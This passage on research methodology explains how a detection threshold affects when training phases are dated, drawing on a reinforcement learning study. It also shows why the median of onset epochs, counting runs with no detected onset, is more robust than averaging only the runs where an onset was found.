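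The threshold affects when a phase is dated as well as how often false alarms occur. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) follows an agent that passes through several strategies during training, and dates each phase by when the agent's behaviour comes within distance δ of an example of that phase's strategy. Lowering δ from 0.15 to 0.085 increased the number of checkpoints between the first two phases by up to 43%. Raising it above 0.16 made the rule detect the second phase too early, because δ was then larger than the distance between the two strategies.

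In the sentiment study, the researcher should therefore choose the margin and the number of consecutive checkpoints before anyone looks at the curves. Afterwards, the researcher can vary the margin and report how far the onset moves.

The rule also has to cover runs in which no onset appears. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning* includes only runs in which all three phases were detected, so a stricter threshold changes which runs are in the average. Suppose three of five classifiers start to use the capitals at epochs 4, 6 and 8, and the other two have not started by epoch 20. The average of the three known onsets is epoch 6, but this ignores the two slowest runs. The median of all five is epoch 8, and the researcher can compute it without knowing when, or whether, the last two would have started.
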